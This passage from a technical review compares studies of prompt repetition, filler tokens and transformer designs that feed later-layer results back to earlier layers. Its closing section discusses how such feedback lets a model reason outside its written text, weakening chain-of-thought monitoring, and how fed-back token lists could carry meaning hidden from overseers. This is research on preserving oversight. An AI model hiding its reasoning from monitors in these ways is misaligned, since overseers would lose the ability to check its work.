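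### Earlier work on reading twice

Before these tests, *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models reasoned better when they read a question twice, with some exceptions on ChatGPT. *Read Before You Think* (2025) calls the problem that re-reading addresses "backward dependencies", where understanding an earlier part of a question requires a later part. For example, the last sentence of a math problem might correct its first number.

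Springer and colleagues used repetition to produce better embeddings, which here are vectors that represent whole texts so that a program can compare them. They gave the model a sentence twice and took the vectors only from the second copy, where every word comes after a complete copy of the sentence.

Repeating only the question is much less useful. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no significant gain in any of five models when the question was repeated three or five times after the passage. This is unsurprising, because the tokens of a question at the end can already attend to the whole passage. But putting the question both before and after the passage didn't help either, although it let the passage's tokens attend to the question. So it doesn't always matter if the passage is processed without the question as context, at least when the answer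 is a phrase that the model can find in the passage.

### What the second copy adds

Repeating the prompt changes several things. Tokens in the second copy can take in text that came after them in the first. The last token can read the same information from an additional place, closer to the end. The model also does more computation before it answers, because it processes the added positions through every layer. Any of these changes could explain the 47 wins.

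Questions that connect several documents provide some of the better evidence for missing context. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* that changing only the order of the relevant documents could shift a model's score by up to 26 points. That figure overstates the practical effect, because they identified the best and worst orders by how much probability the model gave to the right answer. With four documents, this means comparing the best and worst of 24 possible orders.

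Their results by question type are more informative. Linked questions require a fact from one document to find the next, while comparison questions only compare two things, such as two people's ages, so order should matter less for them. On the HotpotQA benchmark, a second copy of the documents raised scores on the linked questions by 4 to 9 points in all five models, but lowered scores on the comparison questions in four of them. On a second benchmark, scores on both types improved, but the linked questions gained more in every model. Order doesn't fully explain the results, because Phi-3.5-mini scored 26 on the HotpotQA comparisons with one copy, 23 with two and 41 with three.

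Yu and colleagues also explain why more than two copies can help with order. If document B comes before document A, two copies give B A B A, which contains A followed by B. In general, k copies of a sequence of k documents contain the documents in every possible order.

### Deleting the first copy

If the second copy helps because its vectors hold better information, the model should be able to answer without the first. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PARTREP* as one of the baselines for their own method. They processed both copies, deleted the first copy's stored vectors, and let the model answer from the second. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

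| Test | One copy | Two copies | Two copies, first deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 47.5% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| ARC (school science) | 79.8% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 84.2% | 87.3% | 76.6% |
| Average of seven tests | 66.9% | 68.5% | 64.4% |

On MedQA, nearly all of the gain from repeating the prompt remained after the first copy was deleted, so the gain there can't come from having two copies to read. On ARC, half remained. The large loss on GSM8K suggests that the model still needs the first copy when it writes out a solution. But the first copy would normally include the opening token, which many heads use as an attention sink, so some of the loss may come from disrupting attention in general.

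The main method of Widjaja and colleagues repeats only part of the prompt. It scores each token by how hard it was to predict from the text before it,

score(t_i) = −log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1))

and appends the highest-scoring 15% after a line telling the model to pay attention to them. A small network estimates the scores partway through the layers, which avoids a full extra pass. This raised the average to 68.3%, most of the gain from full repetition, with 59% of the memory for stored keys and values.

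Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, so the gain in this small model depends on what the extra positions contain, not just on having them. The result doesn't show whether the selected tokens help because their repeated copies take in later context or because those copies are near the end. The differences are also small, and each score comes from a single run.

*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) repeated only the instructions on how to work through a task. This changed how models carried out the procedure but not their overall accuracy.

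### More room to compute

Padding can improve newer models' answers, although the padding control seems to rule out extra computation. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on math problems with no written reasoning. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.2% with five copies of the problem, and to 51.0% with one copy followed by the numbers from 1 to 300.

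The models differed widely on 600 arithmetic problems, each with six to eight numbers.

| Model | One copy | Ten copies | One copy, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |

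Meaningless filler helped Opus 4.5 nearly as much as repeating the problem did, so most of the model's gain could come from extra computation. GPT-5.2 improved only with repeats, and filler badly hurt Gemini 3 Pro, so the content of the added text matters for these two models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which Leviathan and colleagues also tested, did not improve significantly with repeats or filler.

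DeepSeek V3 can use filler on other problems, though. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave it worked examples that also contained filler. Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on problems that add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Periods didn't help on the benchmarks used in the padding control, but that doesn't show that the model can't compute over them.

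Brauer and colleagues also traced how the filler helps. Without filler, the answer position at layer 40 gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, it gave 3% or 4% to the question and 13% to 18% to the filler. The filler tokens attended to the question, and the researchers found the intermediate values there using the logit lens. When they replaced the filler's keys and values with those from another problem, that problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time.

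Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because its tokens couldn't attend to the question. A second copy of the prompt comes after the first copy of the question, so its tokens could serve the same purpose as filler while also containing the problem. This would fit Greenblatt's finding that repeats are generally more reliable than filler, especially in weaker models.

### A question before or after a picture

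Researchers can vary the order over a longer distance in models that accept images, because one image can take up thousands of positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested different orders on Qwen3-VL-8B, using benchmarks that give credit only if the model answers every question in a related group correctly.

| Order | NaturalBench | Winoground |
|---|---|---|
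| Question, image | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| Image, question | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| Question, image, question | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4% | 40.3% |

A question placed first influences how the model processes the image. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, the logit lens showed words such as "adult" and "chase" at parts of the image. Yet putting the question first gave the worst results. Extra copies of the image raised the NaturalBench score only to about 28%, and up to 120 padding tokens didn't raise it at all. A short cue after the image raised it to 29.2%, and the full question after the image raised it to 35.0%.

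Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the question has to be close to the answer. In their knockout experiment, blocking the answer position from reading the question lowered the score by 5.6 points when the question came last, but did not lower it when the question came first.

Missing context could explain much of this too. Question tokens can attend to the image only if they come after it. When the question came last, blocking the answer position from attending to the image did not hurt performance, so information about the image must have reached that position through later tokens, most likely those of the question. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the second question in place but blocking it from attending to the image.

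Training also affects the result. The order "question, image, question, image" scored 35.4%, two points below "image, question, image, question", although the content is identical. The better order repeats the format the model saw in training. In Gemma-3-27B, putting the question first or last made almost no difference, but repeating the question still helped on both benchmarks.

### When repetition does harm

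Some other models do score lower when the whole prompt is repeated. Widjaja and colleagues found that repeating it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 74.0% to 72.9% in a small Gemma 4 model. Repeating only selected tokens raised both models' scores slightly.

Each extra copy of a prompt also repeats any irrelevant text in it. On one type of four-step question, Yu and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini scored 35 with one copy of the documents, 37 with two and 23 with three. In an artificial task about lists of numbers, many repeats made Qwen2.5-7B worse when the prompt included irrelevant lists, but not when it contained only the relevant one. Repeating a false statement is also risky. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) shows that repeated assertions can change a model's answer, though the effect levels off and some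 answers don't change.

Even when the repeated text is a single word, the effect of repetition depends on where the model has to use that word. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times. More copies made the noun more likely as the word immediately after the repetitions. When the clause "The word I keep thinking about is" followed the repetitions, the noun's probability as the next word rose with the first few copies and then usually fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 22.3% after three copies to 6.5% after 30.

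Wang reports a drop from the peak in all 13 models, but this measure can't be negative, because the peak is the highest value at any number of copies, including 30. In 12 of the 13 models, the average curve started to fall before 30 copies, which is better evidence. Dilution doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the three decoder models Wang examined, the block as a whole received more attention as it grew (from 11% to 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B), while the noun became less likely.

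## Architectures that feed later-layer results back to early layers

Every language model returns some of its results to the bottom layer, because each token it generates becomes part of its next input. Since 2020, researchers have designed several models that also send vectors, which can hold more information than a token, from high layers to lower ones. These models relax the rule that a layer can read only what lower layers have computed, so they can be used to test whether that rule causes the errors that researchers attribute to results forming in too late a layer.

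### Written reasoning as feedback

If a model identifies John Lennon in too late a layer to recall whom he married, it can first write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and then recall his wife as it would for a question that named him.

Each generated token also starts another pass through the layers. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before it answers can therefore apply about 3,200 layers in sequence instead of 32.

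However, a token carries at most about 17 bits back to the early layers, while the 4,096 numbers it stands in for take up 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits each, though much of that is probably redundant. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that picking one token also discards the other candidates. If a model gives "river" a probability of 55% and "loan" 45%, and then writes "river", its next input doesn't include how close the two probabilities were.

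Mozer and colleagues object to using written reasoning for inferences that people make automatically, such as choosing the sense of "bank". They also give an example in which writing a result down didn't help. In a guessing game, Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that it had picked 42, but when the player guessed 42, it answered "lower".

### The Feedback Transformer

Fan and colleagues built the first of these designs, the Feedback Transformer, in 2020. It combines the vectors from all layers at a position into one memory vector:

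m_t = Σ_ℓ a_ℓ h(t, ℓ)

where the learned weights a_ℓ are positive and add up to one. Every layer at later positions attends to these memory vectors, so even the bottom layer can use a result from the top layer of the previous token.

In one test, the model read simple programs of 100 statements, such as "x = 5", "y--" and "if x = 4: y++", and had to print the variables' values. A standard transformer has trouble here because each update to a variable moves its current value up one layer, until no layers are left.

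| Model | Three variables | Five variables |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, 4 layers | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Standard transformer, 8 layers | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 82.8% | 32.1% |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1% | 92.6% |

Doubling the layers roughly doubles the computation per token, yet it helped little with three variables and not at all with five. The LSTM can update its state at every step, but it has to store all the variables in a single vector.

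Fan and colleagues also tested feeding back different layers in a six-layer model that predicted ordinary text. Feeding back only the top layer worked almost as well as feeding back the full mixture of layers, while feeding back only the first layer did no better than a standard transformer. The benefit therefore depends on feeding back results from high layers, and recurrence alone isn't enough.

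However, training has to process each text one token at a time. On a language modelling benchmark, the Feedback Transformer processed 84,400 words per second in training, compared with 296,000 for a standard transformer. It generated text faster than the standard transformer because all its layers share one set of keys and values, but its slow training makes the design impractical for models that learn from trillions of tokens.

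### Back attention

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, avoid this by running the model twice. The first pass is an ordinary one and produces the vectors at every layer. An extra attention step then forms queries from the input to a low layer, and keys and values from the higher layers:

B = softmax[(h_low W_Q)(h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d] (h_high W_V) W_O

The model adds B to the input of the low layer and runs the layers above it again. This resembles back-patching, except that the model learns which positions and layers to copy from.

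The design grew out of a study of prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The vector at "mother" can identify Maria, his mother, but can't contain information from "spouse", which comes later. In 568 such questions about people, Llama-2-7B preferred the right answer in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate person in 42.4%. In the failures, the last token received information from the vector at "mother" at around layer 28. This raised the score for Leopold, the right answer, but raised Maria's more.

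Yu and colleagues inserted back attention at layer 6 of four existing models and trained only the new weights. On two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' data set, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral-7B. For the Mozart question, after training, the last token attended to layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where the analysis had located the useful information.

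These are large gains on the questions that prompted the theory of late results, but they come from comparing a model trained for the task with one that was not. Training also teaches a model the format of the questions and the kinds of answers to expect. A fair control would train the same number of new weights without access to higher layers.

Yu and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer transformer got 83.8% right, a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%, and a two-layer transformer 92.5%. The back-attention model used 57% as many weights as the two-layer model, but it runs its single layer twice, so it does about as much computation. The experiment therefore shows that back attention can save weights, but not that feedback is better than an extra layer.

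### Lookahead keys

The reading rule also prevents later text from changing an earlier token. Song and colleagues relax this part of the rule with lookahead keys, which the model updates as new text arrives. After t tokens, the lookahead key of an earlier token s is

u(s, t) = Σ sigmoid(q_s · k_j / √d) v_j, summed over j from s + 1 to t

This works like an attention head that attends forward from token s to all the tokens that have followed it so far. The sigmoid gives each later token a separate weight between zero and one, so irrelevant tokens can get weights near zero. When another token arrives, the model only needs to add one term to each sum.

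Each token also keeps an ordinary key. A later token computes its score for s as

score = ordinary score − SiLU(query · u(s, t) / √d)

where SiLU(x) = x × sigmoid(x). This function never falls below about −0.28, so subtracting it can raise a score by at most 0.28 but can lower it without limit. Lookahead keys are therefore mainly a way to reduce attention to earlier tokens that later text has made less relevant.

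In "the old man the boat", updating the key for "man" after "the boat" appears could make later tokens attend less to "man". It couldn't correct what those tokens copy from "man", because Song and colleagues leave the values fixed. They suggest that updating the values might help too, but they don't yet have an efficient way to do it. Lookahead keys also don't return later layers' results to earlier layers, since each layer builds them from its own inputs.

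Computing every version of every key during training would take time proportional to the cube of the text's length. Song and colleagues found an equivalent calculation that takes time proportional only to the square of the length, as ordinary attention does. During generation, the model must store four kinds of vector for each token instead of two.

In the largest model tested, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, lookahead keys lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.31 to 10.92. With five worked examples in the prompt, its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.0% to 51.8%. In the smallest model, perplexity fell by only 0.1.

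Perplexity was equally good, at 10.90, when each key took in only a limited stretch of the text that followed it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from nearby words. If so, these gains are weak evidence about how well the method handles a question at the end of a long passage, which is the case where repeating the prompt helps.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues return the whole top-layer vector to the bottom. The full-bandwidth transformer combines this vector with the token that the model has just chosen and uses the result as the next input:

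u_t = (W_H h_(t−1)) ⊙ sigmoid(W_G e_t)

Here h_(t−1) is the top-layer vector from the previous position, e_t is the embedding of the token just chosen, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The sigmoid turns the embedding into gates between zero and one, so the token determines how much of each part of the old vector is kept. Wang and colleagues chose this form so that the model couldn't ignore the old vector, although in a smaller test they found no sign that models ignore it when the two parts are added instead of multiplied.

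The extra step slowed generation by about 2%. Training is harder, because the input at each position depends on the finished vector at the one before. Wang and colleagues approximate that chain with several passes over the same text:

1. The first pass is ordinary and produces a top-layer vector at every position.
2. The second pass moves each of those vectors one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs all positions through the layers again in parallel.
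3. Any further pass does the same with the vectors from the pass before.

The model learns to predict the next token in every pass. With k passes, a vector can influence inputs up to k − 1 tokens later, but in actual use the feedback continues for hundreds or thousands of tokens.

This gap caused an instability. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 200 billion tokens, using one pass for the first 75% of training and two for the rest. The model worked well with two passes, but its prediction error grew with more. When they used three passes for the last 3% of training, the error stayed flat through 30 passes, and in a later test it remained stable through 1,000. They don't know why three passes are enough. The fix stopped working at 400 billion tokens, where they had to use three passes for the whole last quarter of training, or four in the final stage.

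Training with three passes for a quarter of the time and one pass for the rest used 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. The table shows how that model performed after instruction tuning. All the models have about a billion parameters, and the two coding tests allow three attempts.

| Test | Standard, 400B tokens | Standard, 1,000B tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice |
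|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their models match or approach standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Their models did better than that on some tests, but the 1,000-billion-token model also used larger training batches, which makes that comparison less exact. Because training took 1.5 times as much computation, the method's saving in training text is clearer than its saving in computation.

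The best evidence that feedback helps comes from comparing the same weights with it on and off. With feedback off, the model performs about as well as a standard model trained on the same text, so learning to use feedback did little harm to ordinary processing. Turning it on adds 0.7 to 3.6 points with almost the same computation per token, so extra computation during generation can't explain the gain. Before instruction tuning, however, feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500.

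Wang and colleagues also checked what information the lowest layers can access. They gave the model texts that set a variable to zero or one, continued with up to 256 irrelevant operations, and ended in a colon. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the variable's value from the input vector at the colon. Without feedback, the classifier did no better than chance. With feedback from the preceding token, it was right every time. This confirms that the information reaches the lowest layers, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

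### Feedback from a teacher model

Tirosh and colleagues avoid repeated passes for most of training by taking the feedback from another model. Their design, LIFT, feeds back the model's predictions instead of its top-layer vector. It takes the 1,024 most likely next tokens, averages their embeddings, weighted by probability, and combines the result with the embedding of the token the model chose.

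During training, a fully trained "teacher" model processes the same text and supplies these predictions for every position in advance, so the new model can still be trained on all positions in parallel. The new model also learns to match the teacher's predictions, because it will have to supply its own after training. For the last 10% of training, it uses its own predictions and the teacher is no longer needed.

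Predictions have a practical advantage over hidden vectors because two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same tokens, while the numbers in their hidden vectors have no shared meaning.

The table gives results for models with a billion parameters. Lower is better for both perplexity and arithmetic error, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The distilled model is a standard transformer without feedback, trained to match the teacher's predictions.

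| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Arithmetic error | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 107B | 18.81 | 1.99 | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| LIFT, feedback off | 107B | 19.62 | 2.05 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Standard, same tokens | 107B | 19.79 | 2.03 | 50.5% | 32.9% |
| Standard, same computation | 152B | 19.17 | 2.07 | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| Distilled | 107B | 19.40 | 1.95 | 52.0% | 34.8% |

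LIFT leads on most measures, but some margins are tiny, and each billion-parameter result comes from a single training run. At that size, the distilled model beat LIFT on arithmetic, where one would expect feedback to matter most, though LIFT did better at the two smaller sizes that Tirosh and colleagues trained. The equal-computation comparison includes the computation used to run the teacher but not to train it, which is reasonable only if a suitable teacher already exists.

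LIFT provides its full benefit only when it processes a prompt one token at a time, which would be slow for long prompts. Tirosh and colleagues found that a few parallel passes over the prompt recover much of that benefit.

### Better information or more computation

The reading rule limits the length of a chain of steps, but not the total amount of arithmetic. Tirosh and colleagues tested chain length directly with a puzzle in which the model gets a starting order of five objects and a list of shuffles, and has to give the final order. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Theorists have shown that, under a standard assumption, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this puzzle for arbitrarily long lists.

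The models had two layers and were trained on lists of up to 16 shuffles. A standard transformer with eight times the usual training solved lists of up to six shuffles but did no better than chance at 12. LIFT used this transformer as its teacher and had one-eighth as much training, yet it solved every list of 12 shuffles and half of those with 16. With a recurrent teacher that had mastered the task, LIFT got 96% right at 32 shuffles and 65% at 64, although it had never trained on lists that long.

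The feedback added only 7% to the number of weights, and the standard model still failed after far more training. This is strong evidence that the standard model fails because its results can't return to lower layers. But researchers chose this task because the reading rule makes it hard, so we can't infer from it how often the rule causes errors in ordinary text.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T^2MLR*, added a lookup to the same puzzle, so after each shuffle the model also had to find the current order in a dictionary at the start of the text. Their design sends a vector from a middle layer to a slightly lower layer at the next token. A four-layer version was almost perfect on lists of the length it had trained on, while a standard transformer and an LSTM failed even with more than twice as many training steps.

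They also compared feedback with ways of adding computation. All the models in the table had about 135 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 42.8% |
| Feedback from layer 18 to layer 13 | 44.1% |
| Feedback across all 30 layers | 43.4% |
| Extra pause tokens | 43.3% |
| All layers run twice | 43.0% |
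| Middle layers run three times | 42.7% |

Pause tokens and repeated layers add more computation per generated token than feedback does, but they helped less. Mozer and colleagues explain that repeating layers doesn't fully substitute for feedback because, although it adds depth, a result that changes with every token still moves up through the layers and eventually reaches the top. However, the differences in the table are small, and Cai and colleagues have not yet measured how much scores vary between training runs.

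Longer training times further weaken the case for feedback. The middle-layer design takes two to four times as long to train, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer given the same training time can surpass it. Tirosh and colleagues found something similar at this size. With equal training computation, perplexity was 18.02 for a standard transformer, 18.04 for LIFT, 18.58 for their own version of the full-bandwidth transformer and 19.92 for the middle-layer design. On ordinary text, then, small models can gain as much from training on more text as from feedback.

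Another way to separate the effect of information from that of computation is to leave a trained model unchanged and vary only the vector fed back into it. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, took the vector from layer 18 of Gemma3-4B, added it to the same token's vector at layer 9, and reran the layers above. They then repeated this with two other vectors in place of the one from layer 18.

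| What they added at layer 9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.69 |
| The layer-9 vector itself | 23.90 |
| The layer-18 vector | 22.79 |
| The difference between the two | 21.86 |

Three other models gave the same ranking. The extra pass was the same in every condition, so the improvement depends on what the model receives. But the layer-9 control is weak because, by Ye and colleagues' formula, it multiplies the existing vector by 1.05, so the second pass nearly repeats the first. Adding deep-layer vectors from an unrelated text would better test whether the model needs this particular information.

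Ye and colleagues then trained a small network to choose which differences to return and where. This raised average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and accuracy on questions that combine several pieces of information by 4.7 points. We would expect a larger gain on such questions if late results cause some of the failures.

The main experiments with these designs don't include ambiguous words or renamed capitals, so they don't show whether feedback prevents a model from reading "bank" too early. The back attention experiments come closest to testing the original errors, but they lack the necessary control. A researcher could train two models that differ only in feedback, then sort the standard model's failures by the layer where the intermediate answer appears, if it appears at all. If the reading rule is responsible, feedback should mainly correct failures where that answer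 appears in a late layer, and help much less where it never appears.

### Less text for overseers to read

Developers can monitor a model partly by reading its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that feedback makes this harder, because the model can do more computation between written steps. They suggest building monitors that read the hidden vectors directly.

So far, feedback hasn't made the text from Wang and colleagues' model much shorter. In one set of measurements, it reduced the median solution from 486 to 467 tokens on MATH-500 and from 231 to 224 on GSM8K, but lengthened it from 96 to 108 on HumanEval. The shortening was also weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the example solutions came from ordinary models that write out every step, so training on a model's own solutions might make its reasoning shorter again. Text length is only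 a rough guide to how much reasoning happens outside the text, since that amount can grow while the length stays the same.

An overseer with access to the model could at least recover the hidden vectors later. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the stored keys and values for four solutions from their text alone. After three parallel passes, the rebuilt versions led to the same next token as the originals at 99.88% of positions. The overseer would still have to interpret the vectors. LIFT's feedback may be easier to inspect because it is a list of tokens and their probabilities, but a model could learn to use the unlikely tokens on that list in ways unrelated to their usual meaning.
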